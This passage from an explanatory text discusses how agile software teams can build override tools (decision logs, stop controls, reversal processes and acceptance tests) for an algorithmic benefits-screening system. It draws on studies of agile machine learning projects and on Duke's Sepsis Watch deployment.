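A team that agrees to build a decision log, a stop control and a set of test cases still has to find time for them. Most technology companies plan with *agile* methods, which favour work that a customer can try out within a week or two, and much of the work on an override tool isn't of that kind.

### How agile teams work

Older software projects followed a detailed blueprint. Each specialised team finished its step, documented its decisions and handed the work to the next, so people called the method *waterfall*. Its main weakness, as Kelts and Sharma (2023) explain in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, was that part of the project had to start again from the top if a problem came up late or the customer's needs changed.

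An agile team begins with a *minimum viable product*, the smallest version that a customer can test. It then improves the product in *sprints*, which often last a week or two. The team keeps unstarted work in the *backlog*, a list ranked by value to the customer. Many items are *user stories*, which describe a need in one sentence, such as "As a reviewer, I want to see the date of each record, so that I can tell an old address from a false one." The team meets briefly every day. It writes little down because a detailed plan would soon be out of date.

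### What critics say

Kelts and Sharma call agile, in its usual form, "a recipe for algorithmic disaster". An organisation can assess a system's impact only if it knows how people will use the system, and in an agile project that use keeps changing. The benefits office might first use a score to sort the queue and, three sprints later, use it to stop payments. An assessment of the first use would help little with the second, where a wrong score can leave someone unable to pay their rent.

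Kelts and Sharma also argue that overlapping teams spread responsibility so thinly that nobody looks at the whole. This could easily lead to the fault in which a nightly program restored a stop that reviewer R17 had lifted. One developer builds the release button and another builds the nightly program. Each part passes its own tests, but nobody is responsible for what happens to the claim overnight. A written description of both parts might reveal the conflict, but Kelts and Sharma describe agile as "allergic to documentation".

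Their last complaint is that agile rewards speed and goals that are easy to measure. Developers may tune a model to pass automated checks, or respond to a serious weakness with a quick fix when they should rethink the design.

The essay is an opinion piece and contains no data. Kelts and Sharma would keep agile but put a trained "ethics owner" on each team, bring back some documentation and accept some deliberate delay.

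### Why override tools sink down the backlog

An additional problem is that several parts of override tools give users no new feature, so progress on them is hard to show at the end of a sprint. A developer can show managers that a model catches more fraud, but a decision log looks the same to them after two weeks of work.

A stop control or a rollback is useful only when something goes wrong. Suppose one bad release a year wrongly blocks 200 more claims if the team has no stop control. At £200 a claim, the control is worth £40,000 a year. A search tool that saves reviewers a tenth of their time is worth £1,000 per two-week sprint, or £26,000 a year. The stop control is worth more, but it helps in only one of the year's 26 sprints. A team that ranks its backlog by what would help in the next sprint will therefore build the search tool first.

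This applies less to the button that releases a single claim. The office's model wrongly stops 60 claims a day, so reviewers would notice within an hour if the button were missing. With a more accurate model, even that button might seem unimportant.

Frequent model updates can also make reviewers' experience out of date. Suppose model 4.2 is wrong about eight in ten of the claims it stops for an address mismatch, and reviewers learn to release these after a quick look. Developers then fix most of the problem, and model 4.3 is wrong about only two in ten. Nothing on the reviewers' screen has changed, and those who keep the old habit now pay eight bad claims out of every ten stopped, up from two.

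### What short cycles do well

Another important advantage of agile for override tools is that people see the product while it is still easy to change. Under waterfall, reviewers might first see their screen after a year, when moving a field means reopening finished work. In an agile project, a designer could give three reviewers a paper sketch and ten old claims in the first week. If none of them can work out why claim 48213 has an address mismatch, the designer can add the date of the register copy to the sketch that afternoon.

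Kelts and Sharma accept much of this. They say that agile avoids isolated teams and lets checks run throughout a project, whereas a waterfall project wouldn't reveal a problem until it reached the stage with the relevant check. Leijnen, Aldewereld and colleagues go further in *An Agile Framework for Trustworthy AI*, arguing that agile principles suit turning general ethics guidelines into requirements for a particular system. Their paper is a position paper, so it has no more data behind it than the critics' essay.

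*Managing Paradoxical Tensions in the Implementation of Explainable AI for Product Innovation*, by Amarilli, Uboldi and colleagues, describes how a confectionery manufacturer worked with an AI company on a tool that predicts the properties of new recipes. They began with a trial version and then refined it into a web application. In early meetings, the manufacturer's staff said they wouldn't trust a result without seeing the reasons for it. The tool later included a module that shows how each ingredient affects the prediction, and recipe experts used it to spot effects that made no sense to them. The account draws on 21 interviews and more than 20 project meetings. Three of the researchers work for an AI company. The manufacturer still tests promising recipes in a laboratory, a safeguard that the benefits office lacks.

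### What happens in development teams

There is little research on agile AI projects, and most of it is about planning. Romao, Villamizar and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Management for Machine Learning*, found 27 papers published between 2008 and 2024. The most commonly reported problem was estimating how long machine learning work will take. Preparing data or training a model may not fit into a two-week sprint, and nobody knows in advance whether an experiment will succeed.

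Only a few of the 27 papers that Romao and colleagues reviewed dealt with ethics. One proposed adding an ethical condition to each user story. Nine of the 27 had no empirical evaluation, and only one reported an experiment. None of the review's themes concerns override tools, so the review can't show whether agile teams neglect these tools.

The same research group then tried out its own method, RefineML, which builds on an earlier approach, Agile4MLS. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) followed a ten-person team for six months as it built fraud protection for a Brazilian cybersecurity company. The team kept separate backlogs for the model and the rest of the software, and built a stand-in that imitated the model's expected output so software developers didn't have to wait for the real one.

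Within two sprints, the team had a working scam detector that performed better than the company's existing solution. But the results support some of the critics' concerns. Staff found the initial specification useful but long, and it risked becoming a "dead document" that nobody consulted again. The team also did not solve the problem of estimating the work. The evidence comes from 12 people, and the paper's first author helped the team apply the method.

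The interviews and questionnaires covered developers, a project lead and a business owner, but nobody whose job was to judge the system's warnings. Any agile team can easily make this mistake, because the "customer" whose feedback guides the work is often the person who pays for it. In the benefits office that would be a manager, who may care most about a short queue. A team can get feedback from the customer every week without ever watching a reviewer use the screen.

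The stand-in would be useful for override tools too. A developer could make it produce wrong scores on purpose, so reviewers could practise correcting errors before the real model existed.

Studies of explanations suggest that people outside the development team get less support. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, mostly in Germany. Ten described difficulty explaining a system to non-technical people. Data scientists had established methods, including Shapley values, for technical and legal audiences, but no standard method for end users. Three interviewees also mentioned a lack of resources. The study covers explainability in general, and a company that explains its model badly might still have a good override control.

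Two other accounts are even less specific. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (2024), by de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, reports that the 25 practitioners interviewed often worked on fairness, inclusiveness and reliability but paid less attention to transparency and accountability. *Responsible AI in Agile Software Engineering* (2025), by Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues, draws on experience at four companies, including Spotify, but is about developers who use AI to write software.

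Data scientists often build a first model in a *notebook*, a document in which they run code piece by piece and look at each result. They notice when something is wrong, so the notebook needs few automatic checks. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about turning such prototypes into working products. Practitioners added structured logs, audit trails and monitoring, among other things, at that stage. Shome and colleagues call the postponed work "oversight debt".

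Adding a log late does more harm than adding a search tool late, because a team can't record what reviewers saw before the log existed. These studies suggest that override tools will arrive late, but they don't show that agile development is the cause, because none of them compares agile teams with teams that work differently.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, a review tool, with the people who would use it. Every hour, the tool estimates how likely each adult in the emergency department is to develop sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection that doctors can treat but easily miss at first.

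The model doesn't start treatment. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the model's results on a tablet, reads the records of high-risk patients and phones the emergency doctor. The doctor decides whether the patient has sepsis, and the nurse then checks that staff complete the recommended tests and treatments in time.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses' feedback changed the application. An early version had a "snooze" state that hid a patient for 12 hours. This flaw might look harmless in a specification, but a nurse who snoozed a patient in the morning wouldn't have seen the patient's condition worsen on the application that afternoon. The next version removed the snooze state and sorted patients into four lists, so that every patient stayed visible.

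Before launch, the system ran on live data for three months without guiding care. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold, and the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour.

Staff found other problems only once they were using the system. Nurses had been phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages on to the bedside nurse, so the team told them to call the bedside nurse directly. Nurses had also started using a paper form alongside the tablet. An update in early 2019 let them comment on any patient, raised the comment limit from 80 to 200 characters, and showed which tests a doctor had ordered and which were complete. A committee of nurses, doctors and managers approved each change. According to DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, a page by the hospital's innovation institute, nurses and emergency doctors who attended the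 committee led the redesign.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). The nurses liked the application and had found their own ways of making it acceptable to doctors. They combined several patients into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and mentioned something from the patient's record to show that they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call such effort "repair work" and argue that it often goes unnoticed and undervalued.

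Doctors were less enthusiastic. One said every call was "completely disruptive to workflow". Another noticed that ordering a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, reliably led to a call about an hour later. The model was apparently reacting to the doctor's own suspicion, so the call provided no new information. The team later stopped requiring nurses to phone if the doctor had already clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

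The nurses felt uncomfortable calling about a patient with little information on file, so they sometimes waited for more, which may have reduced the benefit of an early warning. A designer who looked only at the screen wouldn't have found this delay.

Short cycles helped Duke improve the tool, but the project still took far more than a few sprints. It began in April 2016 as a 12-month pilot and launched in November 2018. Staff, not counting students and trainees, spent about 8,000 hours on it, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week just building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department.

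How much patients benefited is less clear. DIHI says Duke has doubled its completion rate for the required three-hour steps, as reported to the US government. But in the team's own data from before the launch, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received all three steps it tracked on time. That figure can't double, so the claim must use a different measure or group of patients. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the training and phone calls.

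The developers helped write both studies, and four of the 15 people interviewed had worked on the design. Neither study measured how often nurses or doctors corrected a wrong alert. Sepsis Watch is good evidence that staff find faults that developers miss, but much weaker evidence that the finished tool leads to better decisions.

### A first release for the benefits office

The office can keep its sprints as long as its first live release includes a decision log, a manual way to reverse a result and a way to stop the system. The team shouldn't rank these against new features, because the office can't safely run the model without them.

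The log comes first, since nobody can fill it in later. The reversal process can be clumsy at first. A supervisor might phone the payments team and enter the correction by hand, which takes perhaps five minutes. With 49 releases a day, this would take about four hours, but if the office starts with a tenth of its claims, it takes about 25 minutes a day. Charts of feature contributions and tools for editing thresholds can wait.

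Like Duke, the office should first run the model without acting on its decisions. For a month, the office could pay claims as before, record which ones the model would have stopped, and investigate a sample. This gives the team real errors to design for and doesn't cost any claimant money.

### Stories and acceptance tests

An *acceptance test* is a check that the team agrees on before starting a work item and that the item must pass to count as finished. For override tools, the test should check the override's effect beyond what the screen shows.

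| User story | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| As a reviewer, I want a claim I release to stay released, so that the claimant gets the money | Release a test claim and run the nightly programs. The next morning, the bank has one payment instruction and every connected system shows the release |
| As a reviewer, I want to see the date of each record, so that I can tell an old address from a false one | Reviewers who haven't seen the screen before find the cause of a mismatch without help |
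| As a supervisor, I want to stop scoring, so that a fault can't spread | Stop a test system during a busy day's claims. No further refusals or letters go out, and waiting claims follow the fallback |
| As a claimant, I want to send new evidence after a refusal, so that someone can correct it | Add a document to a refused test claim. The claim returns to a reviewer with the first decision still on file |
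| As an auditor, I want to repeat a decision, so that I can check it | Someone outside the team replays a test claim using only the log |

The first test would have caught the nightly program that put R17's stop back. Software can run this test after every change, so a developer who later rewrites the nightly program will learn the same day if it breaks the release button. The test of record dates needs real people. If one reviewer spends an hour on it each sprint, the office completes six fewer reviews, which is a small loss compared with discovering after launch that nobody understands the screen.

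The team can also add a general rule to its *definition of done*, the checklist that every item has to pass. If a new feature can affect a claimant, the team must build and test a way to undo that effect in the same sprint. A feature that sends refusals to the local council, for example, isn't finished until it can also send corrections.

One person should own the override tool and be able to delay a release. The model owner is a poor choice, because delaying a release may mean admitting that the new model is worse. The tool's owner also needs a deputy and regular contact with reviewers. Everyone else may leave work on the tool to its owner, so developers should still write and run the tests for their own work.

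### Replaying past errors before a release

Before a new model goes live, the team should run it on old claims with confirmed answers, using the inputs stored in the log. These claims must include some that the old model got wrong and some that it got right, and developers must keep all of them out of the training data.

A test set of only past errors would make almost any new model look good, because the old model got every one of those claims wrong and a model that is merely different will get some of them right. Suppose the office tests model 4.3 on 200 past errors and 200 past successes. It corrects 150 of the errors (75%) and gets 12 of the successes wrong (6%).

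That improvement may not carry over to daily use, because the current model makes only about 70 errors a day and gets 930 claims right. If the test claims are typical, model 4.3 would correct about 53 of the 70 errors and add about 56 new ones, leaving about 73 errors a day. The test set has only 200 past successes, so the number of new errors could plausibly be from about 30 to 95. The team should test more claims that the current model got right before deciding.

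A total can also hide a serious mistake. If a family lost its home because of the old model's decision and the new model would make the same one, the team should delay the release until it has fixed the error or added a rule that sends such claims to a reviewer.

### When a new model means new training

If a new model confused reviewers, the office would need many months to detect a moderate fall in the share of errors they catch, because it has only a few test cases a day. It therefore has to decide whether to train staff based on how the model has changed, which the team can measure before the release by running both versions on the same claims.

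| What the comparison shows | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Similar kinds of errors at similar rates | Tell reviewers the version has changed |
| The error rate for a familiar kind of stop moves by 10 to 25 percentage points | Show reviewers the new rate and a few examples before the release |
| The rate moves by more than 25 points, a new kind of error appears, or the score has a new meaning | Train reviewers on old claims before the release, and check more of their decisions for two weeks |

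Model 4.3 would call for full training, because its error rate for address mismatches fell from 80% to 20%. No study supports these exact limits, so the office should adjust them as it learns. The office also needs enough investigated claims of each kind. With 30 claims, an error rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so an apparent change of 10 points may be due to chance. About 250 claims would reduce the margin to 5 points.

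Training three reviewers for an hour takes as much time as 18 reviews. If the model changed every sprint, the office could need 26 training sessions a year, and reviewers would barely get used to one version before the next arrived. The office would do better to release new models four times a year, apart from urgent repairs, and update the screens and other software every sprint.
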